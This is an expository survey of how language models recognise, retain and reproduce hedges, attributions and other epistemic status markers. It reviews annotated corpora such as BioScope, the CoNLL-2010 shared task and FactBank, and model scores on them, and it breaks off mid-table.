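# Do Language Models Preserve the Epistemic Status Markers of Their Training Text?

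## Epistemic status markers and what it would mean to preserve them

An epistemic status marker is a word, phrase or label that shows how certain a claim is, who holds it or where it came from. "The drug reduces migraines", "the drug may reduce migraines" and "they say the drug reduces migraines" describe the same effect, but a careful reader relies on them to very different degrees. Language models learn from text that contains all these kinds of sentence, and people then use the models to answer questions and to summarize or rewrite documents. A model can keep, change or drop a marker at any of these steps.

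### The kinds of marker

The examples here all concern one invented drug.

| Kind | Example | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | The drug reduces migraines. | The writer vouches for the claim without qualification |
| Hedge | The drug may reduce migraines. | The writer's commitment is weaker |
| Booster | The drug undoubtedly reduces migraines. | The writer's commitment is stronger |
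| Factive verb | Doctors realize that the drug reduces migraines. | The writer takes the claim for granted |
| Evidential | I saw the drug reduce her migraines. | How the writer came by the information |
| Attribution | The manufacturer claims that the drug reduces migraines. | A named source holds the claim |
| Opinion | In my view, the drug is the best one for migraines. | The claim is the writer's own judgement |
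| Rumour | They say the drug reduces migraines. | Somebody holds the claim, but nobody in particular |
| Document-level label | "Retracted", above an article on the drug | The status of everything underneath |

Linguists have studied most of these markers since at least the 1970s, and their terminology has changed. The term "hedge" goes back to Lakoff's *Hedges* (1972), which treats truth in natural language as a matter of degree. In the journal version, Lakoff (1973) describes hedges as words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy" and lists some sixty of them, including "sort of", "technically" and "strictly speaking", but not "may" or "possibly". Hedges in this sense modify how far something belongs to a category. A penguin is sort of a bird, but "a robin is sort of a bird" is false, because a robin simply is one.

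Later linguists extended the term to cover a speaker's commitment to a whole claim. *Hedging*, an overview on the website of the European University Viadrina, describes how Prince, Frader and Bosk separated the two uses in a 1982 study of how physicians talk to one another. "His feet were sort of blue" makes the colour less exact, while "I think his feet were blue" weakens the speaker's commitment to the claim. *Stance and engagement* (Hyland, 2005), a study of 240 research articles, uses "hedge" in the commitment sense, for words like "might" and "perhaps" that present information as opinion rather than accredited fact. Boosters, such as "clearly" and "obviously", do the opposite. The wider sense of "hedge" covers the claim that the drug "may" reduce migraines.

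People sometimes hedge for reasons other than doubt. Hyland found that academics hedge to show deference to colleagues and to leave them room to disagree. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that people hedge more when addressing someone of higher status. So even a perfect record of where people write "may" would not show exactly what they were unsure about.

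Factive verbs are less visible markers. Kiparsky and Kiparsky (1970), in *Fact*, contrast "I regret that it is raining" with "I suppose that it is raining". Only the speaker who regrets the rain presupposes it, meaning they take it for granted and assert something else about it. The Kiparskys' best-known test for factive verbs is negation. "John doesn't regret that the door is closed" still presupposes that the door is closed. Likewise, "doctors do not realize that the drug reduces migraines" commits its writer to the claim that the drug works, despite the negation. Linguists have since disagreed about which properties make a predicate factive (Degen and Tonhauser, *Are there factive predicates?*), but the contrast between "know" and "think" remains the standard illustration.

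Evidentials mark where information came from, and some languages require them. In Tariana, an Arawak language, a speaker who reports that the dog bit the man must add a suffix to show whether the speaker saw it, heard it, assumed it or learned it from somebody else. Aikhenvald (2004) gives this example in a survey of more than 500 languages, and restricts "evidential" in the strict sense to grammatical systems of this kind. English has no such system, but researchers who work on language models use the term more loosely to include optional phrases such as "I hear that" and "they say". A Tariana sentence is incomplete without its suffix, whereas removing "they say" from an English sentence leaves a well-formed bare assertion, with no sign that anything is missing.

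Epistemic markers can also separate attribution from rumour. Aikhenvald (2015), in *Evidentials*, distinguishes "quotative" forms, which name the source of a report, from "reported" forms, which do not. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) makes the same distinction in English between "Wikipedia says" and "they said", as part of a typology for testing language models with fifty prompt templates. Naming a source can raise or lower a reader's trust, depending on the source. It also shifts responsibility for the claim to that source. A writer who accurately reports a manufacturer's claim that a drug works has written something true even if the drug is useless.

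Labels such as "fiction" and "retracted" differ from other markers because they are separate from the sentences they apply to. A retraction notice leaves the article's wording unchanged, including its boosters, so a reader who sees only one paragraph cannot tell that the journal withdrew the article.

### How a language model learns from marked text

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) formally describes it as a conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model's parameters, or weights, so that it gives a higher probability to each token that actually comes next in a very large corpus. The usual penalty at each position is −log p(xᵢ | x₁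 … xᵢ₋₁), which is small when the model gave the actual token a high probability. For example, a model might learn that "Berlin" is the most probable continuation of "the capital of Germany is" (*Synthetically generated text for supervised text analysis*, 2023).

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of text. To learn what a model does with a hedged claim, a researcher can write a few hundred documents that contain the claim, fine-tune the model on them and then ask it questions. Studying the same question through the pretraining corpus is much harder because developers often don't release it. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) notes that outsiders may have no access to the data even when developers release a model's weights.

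In post-training, developers turn the pretrained model into an assistant by training it on instructions and on people's preferences between answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) stress in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that pretraining imitates what people write, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common post-training method, rewards outputs for their effect on the people who judge them. If those judges prefer confident answers, the assistant can learn to sound confident regardless of how much confidence its training text expressed.

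In the invented sentence "According to a small trial, the drug may reduce migraines," pretraining rewards the model for giving "may" a high probability after "the drug". The opening words help the model predict "may" because reports of small trials often use it, and a model that learns this pattern has learned something real about how people write. When the target is "migraines", the sentence teaches much the same link between the drug and the complaint as "The drug reduces migraines" would. The penalty doesn't depend on how the model would answer a user who asks, in some other context, whether the drug works. That answer depends on a different conditional probability, p(yes | the user's question), which the sentence affects only through the parameters that the two contexts share.

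The objective does not rule out a tentative answer either, and it may indirectly favour one. Articles that hedge a result tend to go on to call for larger trials, so a model that tracks how firmly an author holds a claim will predict the rest of the article better. Andreas makes this argument more generally, using a toy encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and some believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 short articles, each by a single author, and trained a small network to predict them without labelling the author's type. The articles contradict one another, but each follows its author's beliefs, so the network has to infer the author's type to predict the text well.

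To test whether the network had done so, Andreas used what researchers now call a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. For a property with two values, the probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, w·h + b, and checks whether it is above or below zero. In the toy case, a linear model recovered the author's type for 98% of articles it had not seen. A probe's success shows that the information is easy to extract from the activations, but showing that the network uses it requires an intervention. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one type of author, the network mostly wrote what that type believes. A probe can also succeed by detecting something trivial. For example, a probe that separates "the drug may reduce migraines" from "the drug reduces migraines"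 might be detecting only the word "may" rather than uncertainty.

It is harder to say whether a trained model has its own view about the drug. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) treats the probability of a text z as a mixture over speakers' possible beliefs w, or p(z) = Σ p(w) p(z | w), and the model is trained only on the mixture. Andreas concludes that a model trained on people who disagree need not encode any single belief about a proposition; the beliefs belong to the authors it simulates in a given context. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) uses a more permissive standard and looks for signs of belief in the model's behavior. It tests whether the model gives the same answer when a question is paraphrased, and whether changing one answer also changes the answers that follow from it while leaving unrelated ones the same. Researchers can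 apply such tests without settling the philosophical question. Saying that a model has internalized a claim can mean just that it treats the claim as true when it later answers related questions.

Bengio and colleagues propose converting text before training so that most ordinary sources appear in the form "someone claimed x", with author, venue and date. Only measurements, computations, proofs and hypotheses under evaluation would appear as plain statements about the world. The migraine sentence would enter as a record that somebody wrote it, and "The drug reduces migraines" would be a separate hypothesis whose probability the model estimates. They give requirements for this conversion but not a finished algorithm. Ordinary pretraining has no such step, so a model can learn the status of claims only from the text as people wrote it.

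### Five senses of "preserve"

The migraine sentence conveys at least three separate things about the claim's epistemic status: the claim comes from a trial, the trial was small, and the effect is only possible. The "may" could be a hedge by the people who ran the trial or by the writer reporting on it. A model can keep some of this information and lose the rest in five different situations.

The simplest test is recognition. A researcher shows the model the sentence and asks how certain the claim is and what its source is. A good answer is that the writer presents the effect as possible and credits a small trial. A model fails if it classifies the effect as established or names the writer as the source. A model can get part of this right just by spotting the word "may", so harder tests use sentences in which no single word shows the status, such as the one about doctors who do not realize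 that the drug works.

A model may need to use a hedged sentence from its prompt to answer a question, not just describe the sentence. Suppose the prompt says that a small trial suggests a drug may reduce migraines, and the user asks whether it does. "A small trial suggests that it may" preserves the marker, but a flat "yes" does not. A model can also make the opposite mistake of letting an irrelevant hedge affect its answer. If a user asks for the capital of France and adds "I think it's Lyon", the hedge reflects only the user's uncertainty, and the model should still answer Paris.

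Retention concerns what remains in the weights after training, when the sentence is no longer in the model's context. Suppose the sentence was in the pretraining or fine-tuning data, and a user later asks whether the drug helps with migraines. The model has retained the claim's status if its answer is still tentative, ideally with a mention of the small trial. It has failed to do so if the answer is "Yes, it reduces migraines" or a treatment plan that assumes the drug works. A model that never learned the claim will also sound cautious, so a tester has to check that it can report what the trial found. Testing sentence completion alone can also mislead, because a model that has kept the wording but lost the status may complete "According to a small trial, the drug…" with "may reduce migraines" and still answer "yes" everywhere else.

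When a model rewrites a text, it can see the source, but its output has to stand in for that source. A summary that reads "Early evidence from a small study hints that the drug could help with migraines" preserves the source's uncertainty even though it drops "may" and "according to". "The drug reduces migraines" sounds too certain, and "There is no good evidence that the drug works" sounds too doubtful. Both are certainty distortions, which make a claim sound more or less certain than it did in a text whose meaning the model was supposed to keep. The threshold for a distortion is partly a matter of convention, because people disagree about what words like "possible" mean. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which the probabilities people attach to "possible" range from 17% to 89%.

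The remaining sense concerns the markers a model uses when it gives its own answers. These should match its confidence in each answer, called its intrinsic confidence, which researchers estimate from the model's probabilities or from how often repeated samples agree. If a tester asks ten times whether the drug reduces migraines, and the model answers yes six times and no four times, it should say "it may" rather than "it certainly does." If it answers yes all ten times, "it may" understates its confidence, even though the phrase repeats the wording of the training sentence exactly. Whether the yes is correct is a separate question of calibration, the agreement between expressed confidence and how often the answers are right. A model also trained on reports of several large, successful trials should drop the "may" when it gives its own view of the drug, but restore it when asked to summarize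 the small trial.

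## Corpora of hedges, opinion and rumour

Researchers were testing whether software could recognize hedges well before today's language models existed. They needed corpora, collections of text in which people had marked the hedges by hand, so that a program could be trained on one part and tested on the rest. The best-known test is the shared task of the 2010 Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL), in which 23 teams ran their systems on the same texts. Farkas, Vincze and colleagues (2010) explain in *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* that information extraction motivated the task. For example, a program that searches biology papers for pairs of interacting proteins should not record a pair as fact when the authors only speculate that the two interact.

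### Cues and scopes in BioScope

The biology training texts came from BioScope, a corpus of radiology reports, biology papers and abstracts. In *The BioScope corpus*, Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues (2008) describe how two linguists independently annotated more than 20,000 sentences and a third settled their disagreements. The shared task left out the radiology reports and used 14,541 sentences from the papers and abstracts. The organizers annotated 15 more articles in the same way for the test.

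In each speculative sentence, the linguists marked the cue, which is the word or phrase that expresses the uncertainty, and its scope, which is the part of the sentence that the uncertainty covers. In one of their examples, "Mild bladder wall thickening raises the question of cystitis", the cue is "raises the question of". Neither "raises" nor "question" is speculative by itself, but the whole phrase means roughly the same as "suggests". The scope runs from "raises" to "cystitis", so it excludes the thickening. The radiologist saw a thickened bladder wall, and only the diagnosis of cystitis, an inflammation of the bladder, is in doubt. A program that rejected the whole sentence as uncertain would lose the observation along with the diagnosis.

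The annotators kept cues as short as possible and scopes as long as possible. They marked only "likely" in "most likely". They marked "may" and "indicate" as separate cues in "may indicate early reactive airways disease", with one scope inside the other. Where a scope ends depends mostly on grammar. The "possible" in "possible pyelonephritis" covers only the kidney infection, so the patient's fever remains certain. The scope of "seems" can include words that come before it, such as "the treatment" in "The treatment seems to be successful".

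The annotators had to judge words in context and could not rely on a list of suspicious words. They left "appear" unmarked in a sentence about insect larvae that "appear" two days after their siblings, because the verb is literal there. They marked "cannot be completely excluded" as speculative, even though "cannot" usually signals negation. They also counted "or" as a cue in sentences such as one that explains a scan by viral infection or reactive airways disease, because the writer leaves open which of the two it is.

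Farkas and colleagues do not count a claim in a biology paper as uncertain just because it contains an evidential phrase. They discuss a sentence in which a signalling protein "has been reported to contribute" to the development of certain immune cells, while its value as a drug target "remains to be determined". They count the first part as factual information and only the second as uncertain.

### Weasel words on Wikipedia

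The organizers took their other texts from Wikipedia, whose editors tag "weasel words" that make a vague or unsupported statement sound important. One example, from an article on a diet cola, is "Some people claim that this results in a better taste", which doesn't identify the people. The organizers annotated 438 paragraphs that editors had tagged and collected the most frequent weasel phrases. They then gathered more paragraphs, some with those phrases and some without, so that the data would also include harmless uses of typical weasel words. They marked cues but not scopes, because a Wikipedia editor would be expected to rewrite the whole sentence.

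The annotators counted much more than hedges as weasels. They included "possibly" and "rumour has it", but also boosters such as "clearly" and "obviously", and words of praise such as "legendary". Phrases like "it has been mentioned" counted too, although their counterparts in biology papers did not. Any of these could make a sentence "uncertain" for the task. "The drug possibly reduces migraines" and "The drug clearly reduces migraines" could therefore receive the same label on Wikipedia, even though one writer sounds doubtful and the other sounds sure. Both sentences make the claim without support. A system that did well on Wikipedia had learned to find unsupported statements, which is a different skill from judging how certain a writer sounds.

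### What the 2010 scores measured

The first task was to classify sentences as factual or uncertain, separately for biology and Wikipedia. The second task used only biology papers and was to find each cue and exactly where its scope begins and ends. The best systems scored as follows, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain sentences, biology | 85.0 | 87.7 | 86.4 |
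| Uncertain sentences, Wikipedia | 72.0 | 51.7 | 60.2 |
| Cues with their scopes, biology | 59.6 | 55.2 | 57.3 |

Precision (P) is the share of a system's detections that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the real cases that it detects. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which stays close to the lower of the two. Plain accuracy would have been misleading here because only 790 of the 5,003 biology test sentences were uncertain. A program that called every sentence factual would have scored 84% on accuracy but zero on F1, since it would have detected no uncertain sentences.

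The figures in the table mean that the best system on Wikipedia found about 1,150 of the 2,234 weasel sentences and raised about 450 false alarms. Weasel sentences were difficult to detect because they were varied, even though they made up 23% of the Wikipedia test set, compared with 16% for uncertain sentences in biology. Every system had higher precision than recall on Wikipedia, so the patterns they had learned were fairly reliable but missed many cases. Farkas and colleagues point out that the best biology systems looked for cues word by word and considered the neighbouring words, while the best Wikipedia systems treated each sentence as an unordered collection of words. They suggest that biologists hedge in relatively simple patterns and that weasels are more diverse. Context also matters, because "many experts" may be a weasel in one article and a fair summary in another. The few teams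 that also tried to mark the weasel phrases themselves reached an F1 of at most 36.5, compared with 81.3 for cues in biology.

The scope score of 57.3 is low partly because the organizers gave credit only when the cue and both ends of the scope matched the annotation exactly. A system that recognized "raises the question of" in the bladder sentence but started the scope at "Mild" would get no credit, even though it had correctly found that the cystitis was in doubt. It would also get no credit if it found the exact scope but marked only "question" as the cue. The organizers admitted that a stray comma or citation would hardly matter to a user, but exact matching avoided a potentially endless argument over which differences to ignore.

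Even so, strict marking does not fully explain the low score. Working out what a hedge applies to turned out to be quite a different skill from noticing that a sentence contains one. One team beat the winners of the scope task by about 4 points at finding cues, yet finished about 13 points behind them on scope.

### How later models do

Scores on the same or similar texts have since risen, though progress on the Wikipedia sentences was slow. In *You Should Probably Read This*, Katerenchuk and Levitan report that the best F1 had risen from 60.2 to 67.5 by 2017, and they raise it to 70.2 with a recurrent neural network, which reads a sentence one word at a time. Other researchers moved from weasel words to Wikipedia's wider neutrality policy. *A Survey on Semantic Processing Techniques* (2023) cites 71.6% accuracy for a combination of language models in detecting biased sentences. Under the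 neutrality policy, which *Seeing Like an AI* (2024) puts into prompts for language models, editors should avoid stating opinions as facts or facts as opinions, so adding an unnecessary hedge also breaks the rules.

Britto and Khandelwal (2020), in *Resolving the Scope of Speculation and Negation using Transformer-Based Architectures*, fine-tuned three pretrained language models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, and reached F1 scores of up to 95.6 for cues and 97.9 for scope on the BioScope abstracts. The scope score is not comparable with the 57.3 from 2010, because Britto and Khandelwal divided the corpus in their own way, gave the model the cue's location and scored each word separately. Under word-by-word scoring, a scope that wrongly starts at "Mild" in the bladder sentence would still get an F1 of 71.

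Their models also did worse on kinds of text they were not trained on. XLNet, trained on BioScope abstracts, scored 93.7 for cues on other abstracts but only 10.8 on a corpus of consumer reviews. Its scope score fell much less, to about 75, plausibly because scope follows from grammar, which varies little between fields, whereas hedging habits differ by field and each corpus has its own rules about what counts as a cue.

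A large language model can attempt the task with only a written instruction, but it then has trouble with a corpus's unwritten rules. Paige, Soubki and colleagues (2024), in *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives*, used transcripts of people retelling a Road Runner cartoon from memory. Their hedges include "like", "just", "or something" and the ending of "circley". BERT, fine-tuned on these transcripts, reached an F1 of 90.8. GPT-4o, a far larger model, scored 53.6 with one example in the prompt and 71.2 with three fixed examples. With three examples it found 85% of the hedges, but the annotators had not marked about four in ten of the words it flagged as hedges. GPT-4o may well have interpreted the speakers correctly but lacked the rule that "just" counts as a hedge unless it means "only".

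Ningrum, Mayr and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Scientific Uncertainty*, got a similar ranking on 975 sentences from journal articles. GPT-4 was 74% accurate at identifying whether a sentence expressed uncertainty, compared with 80% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa and 81% for the researchers' own system of hand-written patterns. Labelling no sentence as uncertain would have been 55% accurate. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 labelled nearly every sentence as uncertain.

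GPT-4 was also inconsistent. Ningrum and colleagues ran it three times in the setting where it did best, and it gave conflicting labels to 98 of the sentences. It labelled one of these, which contains the phrase "a new hypothesis, that sensory memories can act offline", as a claim twice and as uncertain once. Both labels are defensible, because the sentence's authors assert that they have a hypothesis but not that it is true. The pattern-based system was consistent, but it missed indirect expressions of uncertainty, such as a call to replicate a study with a larger sample.

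Newer models still do poorly when the target is vague. In *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts*, Conway, Hada and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to find uncertain language in invented conversations between nurses changing shifts. They counted hedges, but also phrases such as "later today" and second-hand information such as "night nurse told me". With an optimized prompt, the model's F1 was 41. It was 84 for explicit admissions of ignorance, such as "I don't know his allergies", although this figure rests on few examples.

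The score of 41 reflects the task as much as the model. The two experienced nurses who annotated the transcripts agreed on the broad category barely more often than chance would predict (a Cohen's kappa of 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Conway and colleagues kept only the passages that both nurses had marked, so GPT-5.2 lost points whenever it picked out a phrase that only one of them considered uncertain.

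The modern dataset most similar to the scope task is BioRelFact, a set of 1,767 sentences from biomedical abstracts. In *From Facts to Hypotheses*, Gabryszak, Truong and colleagues (2026) highlighted two items in each sentence, such as a drug and a disease, and asked eight language models how the two were related and how committed the author was to that relation. The five levels of commitment run from fact to denial, with a separate level for relations the author is still investigating. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, reached an F1 of 65.3 for commitment. It scored 71.3 on relations presented as fact but only 37.3 on those presented as possible. The test is demanding because a correct level counts only if the model also names the right relation, and because only 51 relations in the whole set are presented as possible.

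Some of the models' typical mistakes concern the scope of a hedge. Gabryszak and colleagues give the pattern "GENE activator DRUG may alleviate anxiety", which presupposes that the drug activates the gene and hedges only the effect on anxiety. Models labelled the link between drug and gene as merely possible, apparently because "may" was nearby. Where a text said "we hypothesize that" a drug reduces a disease, models chose "possible", but the annotators had chosen "uncommitted" because the writers had so far only proposed the idea. These models detect hedging words easily enough, but they are less reliable at identifying which claim a word affects and how much.

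### Opinions and rumours

The standard English corpus of opinion is MPQA (Multi-Perspective Question Answering), which Wiebe, Wilson and Cardie describe in *Annotating Expressions of Opinions and Emotions in Language* (2005). Its annotators marked expressions of "private states" in news articles, meaning opinions, emotions, speculations and other states of mind that an outsider cannot observe directly. They distinguished explicit mentions of a private state ("doctors fear the drug") from wording that implies one ("this so-called miracle drug"), and both from neutral reports of speech ("the company said that sales began in May"). They also recorded how intense each private state was and whose it was.

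Sources can be nested. In "the minister said that doctors fear the drug", the journalist reports that the minister attributes the fear to the doctors. FactBank, a later corpus, combines such nested sources with judgements of how certain each source is. In MPQA, by contrast, "doctors are sure that the drug works" and "doctors doubt that the drug works" both express private states, so a program can correctly label both as subjective without distinguishing confidence from doubt. Even telling subjective sentences from objective ones is not trivial. Alexander (2025) reports that the winner of a 2024 competition on this task had an F1 of 74, averaged over the two classes.

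Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues introduced PHEME, a corpus of Twitter rumours, in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media by Looking at Conversational Threads* (2016). It contains 330 conversations that began with a rumour about one of nine news events. Journalists labelled each rumour as true, false or unverified. Annotators labelled the tweets for whether they supported or denied the rumour, how certain they sounded and what evidence they offered.

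Only the labels on the tweets concern epistemic status markers. The label on the rumour records the result of later verification, regardless of how the tweets were worded. Suppose one person tweets "The regulator has banned the drug" and another tweets "Hearing that the drug may be banned, can anyone confirm?" If no ban ever came, the rumour is false in both cases, although only the second person was careful. A model that classifies the second tweet as unconfirmed has interpreted it correctly but would still get the rumour's label wrong. A model could also predict the rumour labels well from the kinds of story that tend to be false, while ignoring every hedge. RumourEval, a competition that first used the PHEME data in 2017, scored the two abilities separately, with one task on how replies responded to a rumour and another on whether the rumour was true.

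### From recognizing a marker to remembering it

Background knowledge can also help a model on tests of wording. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) uses GPT-OSS 120B to rate the strength of claims in journal articles. The ratings were lowest in the humanities and social sciences and highest in the formal sciences. This may reflect how scholars in those fields write, but the model may also have used the topic as a clue to certainty. A fairer test would change only the hedge in each sentence.

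Even a perfect score on such a test would show only that a model can recognise markers of epistemic status in a text, not that it retains them after training. None of these corpora tests what a model has learned about cystitis, or about a banned drug, from training on the text.

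## FactBank and the factuality of events according to each source

Hedge corpora show which sentences sound uncertain, but not who is uncertain. This matters in news, where journalists often report claims they don't vouch for. In FactBank, which Saurí and Pustejovsky (2009) built from 208 newswire and broadcast reports, annotators labelled how far each text presents each event as real, with separate labels for the author and for each source the author introduces. Researchers call this property event factuality, although it doesn't depend on whether the event happened.

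In FactBank, "event" covers states as well as happenings. A single word represents each one, usually a verb but sometimes a noun such as "acquisition" or an adjective such as "vulnerable". The corpus has about 9,500 events but 13,460 labels, because one event can have several sources.

### The label scheme

Each label combines a degree of certainty with a polarity, which is positive if the source presents the event as happening and negative if not. The table gives the labels with their counts, which come from de Marneffe, Manning and Potts (2012), in *Did It Happen?*

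| | Happens (+) | Does not happen (−) | Polarity unknown (u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain (CT) | CT+: 7,749 | CT−: 433 | CTu: 12 |
| Probable (PR) | PR+: 363 | PR−: 56 | |
| Possible (PS) | PS+: 226 | PS−: 14 | |
| Unknown (U) | | | Uu: 4,607 |

CTu is for cases like "John knows whether Mary came", where John is certain but the sentence doesn't indicate whether she did. Uu means that the source doesn't know whether the event is real or doesn't commit to an answer.

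Annotators chose between the labels by checking what the source could add without contradiction. In an example from Saurí's (2008) *FactBank 1.0 Annotation Guidelines*, a hostage "probably died" within months of his capture. The writer could add that the kidnappers may have kept him alive for a while, so the death is not certain. Someone who says "It may not change" could add "but it most probably will", which makes the lack of change merely possible. The same addition would contradict "I think it's not going to change", so there the lack of change is probable. If the UN orders Iran to halt its nuclear activities, the next sentence could report that Iran complied or that it refused, and the halt is therefore unknown. Annotators using these tests agreed with a kappa of 0.81, which is high for judgements of this kind.

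CT+ and Uu make up 92% of FactBank's labels, while the four labels for probable and possible events make up only 5%. A system that handles "may" and "probably" badly can therefore still score well by separating what a source asserts from what the source leaves open.

### From one source to several

Murzaku and Rambow (2025), in *Zero-Shot Belief*, explain the task with the sentence "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers." It contains two events, the saying and the phasing out. The author asserts the saying, so that event is CT+ for the author. The verb "said" also introduces Trurit as a source for what follows. The phasing out is CT+ for Trurit, which asserts it, and Uu for the author, who only reports the company's statement.

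A different verb would change what each source is committed to. The table adapts the Trurit sentence to patterns from Saurí and Pustejovsky's *Are You Sure That This Happened?* (2012).

| Trurit … that it is phasing out legacy routers | Author | Trurit |
|---|---|---|
| said | Unknown | Certain |
| knew | Certain | Certain |
| did not know | Certain | Unknown |
| denied | Unknown | Certainly not |
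| supposed | Unknown | Probable |
| pretended | Certainly not | Certain |

Because "know" is factive, the author still presents the phasing out as a fact in the "did not know" row. A program would get this wrong if it treated every "not" as a denial or every embedded claim as hearsay.

Strictly speaking, the last column shows Trurit's view according to the author. Trurit is a nested source, like those in MPQA, and the nesting can go deeper. The guidelines give the example "The newspaper reported that AT&T said it would double its assets." The doubling is certain for AT&T according to the newspaper according to the author. It is unknown for the author and for the newspaper, which only passes on AT&T's statement. It is also unknown for AT&T according to the author alone, since the author hasn't vouched for the newspaper's report that AT&T said anything.

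Sources can also contradict one another within a sentence. Saurí and Pustejovsky discuss a sentence in which a man named Nelles says that Germany has long been "pretending" that nuclear power is safe. Germany presents the safety of nuclear power as a fact, Nelles presents it as false, and the author takes no position. A single label for the sentence would leave out most of this information.

### What readers conclude

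The guidelines told annotators to treat all sources as equally reliable and to use only the sentence in front of them. Under these rules, the author counts as equally uncommitted in "Experts say China is not able to contain bird flu" and "China says it is able to contain bird flu". One odd result is that in "Iraq said it invaded Kuwait because of disputes over oil and money", the author counts as uncommitted even about whether the invasion happened.

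De Marneffe, Manning and Potts object that real readers don't interpret text this way. If a newspaper writes that a company said its chairman resigned, readers reliably infer that the chairman resigned. To measure the effect, they asked ten people to judge whether each of 642 events from FactBank happened or will happen, and didn't tell them to set aside what they knew about the world.

At least six of the ten readers agreed on a label for 500 of the events. FactBank's annotators had marked 156 of these as unknown for the author, but the readers chose that label for only 21 of the 156 and judged 94 certain. The readers mostly agreed with the annotators on other labels, including 146 of the 153 events marked as certainly not happening and 55 of the 59 marked as possible. Almost all the disagreement is about events that the author reports without vouching for, like the phasing out of the routers.

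In these three examples, hedges inside the reported claim affected how far readers believed it much more than the attribution did. All ten readers judged it certain that a chief financial officer had resigned when "the company said" so. When officials said they were "highly confident" that an offer would win approval, all ten chose "probable". When officials said that the number of prisoners "may have climbed" above 8,000, seven chose "possible" and three chose "probable".

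Context also changed how readers interpreted a hedge. All ten readers thought it possible that people who "could become hostages" would become hostages. But when a sentence said that Iraq "could start hostilities" with Israel, six chose "unknown" and only three chose "possible". For about a quarter of the 642 events, two labels each got at least three votes. De Marneffe and colleagues conclude that a system should predict a distribution over labels, since some sentences have no single correct label.

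FactBank's labels could still be correct despite these results, because the readers answered a different question. A company usually knows its own product plans, so a reader of the Trurit sentence can reasonably conclude that the company's claim about the routers is true, even though the author hasn't vouched for it. Both judgements are useful, but a model that merges them will have trouble when the source is less trustworthy. If a user asks about the routers, "yes" matches what most readers would conclude, while "the company says so" also keeps the claim attributed to its source.

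### Two corpora without named sources

Most later corpora of event factuality cover only the author's or speaker's view. CommitmentBank, for example, focuses on clauses that follow verbs like "think" and "know" when the verb is negated or appears under a modal such as "could", in a question or after "if". Its passages come from newspapers, fiction and telephone conversations. At least eight people rated how committed the speaker in each passage is to the truth of the clause. CommitmentBank is a harder test of inference than FactBank because readers often can't tell the answer from the words alone, but it doesn't test whether a model can distinguish the views of several sources.

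*MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) is much larger than FactBank, with 112,276 events labelled from the author's point of view. It merges "probable" with "possible". For events that the text presents as possible or as not happening, the annotators also marked the words that indicate this, such as "might". The best fine-tuned model reached an F1 of 47.6, averaged equally over the five labels, and GPT-4 reached 42.8 on a sample of 2,000 events.

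The scores behind those averages vary widely. GPT-4 scored about 95 on events that the text presents as certain, which make up 94% of the corpus, and about 50 on possible events. It scored only 5 on unknown events, which are extremely rare in MAVEN-FACT. The score for possible events is the most relevant to hedges, and it suggests that GPT-4 often missed these events or labeled events as possible when the annotators had not.

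### Where BERT failed

Before large language models became dominant, researchers usually fine-tuned smaller ones to predict factuality. Jiang and de Marneffe (2021), in *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors*, fine-tuned BERT on seven factuality corpora to rate events from −3 (certainly did not happen) to 3 (certainly happened). Its predictions on FactBank had a correlation of about 0.9 with the annotations. The correlation on CommitmentBank was almost as high when the training data included examples from that corpus, but it fell to 0.59 when the model was trained only on four other corpora.

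BERT had learned which labels usually go with which word patterns, and it failed where the rest of the sentence overrode the pattern. "I don't think that X" usually means that the speaker thinks X is false, so BERT predicted a negative number for similar wording. One speaker introduces the claim that hardly any items had to be amended with "I do not believe I am being unduly boastful". Readers rated that claim 2.3, but BERT predicted −1.94. In another example, a narrator was "convinced" that some people would turn up at a house in Soho, then added "but it appears I was mistaken". Readers rated their arrival −2, but BERT predicted 0.98, close to its usual value for "convinced".

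On FactBank, 44% of BERT's errors were reported events that BERT predicted to be factual but FactBank labels neutral. Jiang and de Marneffe attribute these errors to the other training corpora, which ordinary readers had labeled. BERT had learned to treat what a company says as probably true, as those readers did, which is an error under FactBank's rules.

The early FactBank scores also call for some caution, because Murzaku, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining FactBank*, corrected part of the corpus and declared all previously published results on it invalid. Murzaku, Osborne and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Generative Event Factuality Prediction*, then reported the first experiments on all of FactBank's sources and events together. Earlier systems had attempted a simpler task than the one FactBank's annotators performed.

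### Large language models on the full task

Murzaku and Rambow gave the full task to seven large language models without fine-tuning them on it. The models had to produce triples of source, event and label for 280 test sentences, which contain 1,326 annotated triples. A triple counted as correct only if all three parts matched FactBank's annotation.

In the unified set-up, the large model used one prompt to find the events, identify the sources and assign the labels. In the hybrid set-up, a small fine-tuned model, DeBERTa, found the events first and the large model did the rest. Splitting the work made sense because FactBank has intricate rules about which words count as events. DeBERTa found events with an F1 of 89.0, compared with 83.3 for the best large model tested on that step. The table gives F1 scores from a single run of each model.

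| Model | Author, unified | Author, hybrid | Nested, unified | Nested, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 73.2 | 78.9 | 18.9 | 19.2 |
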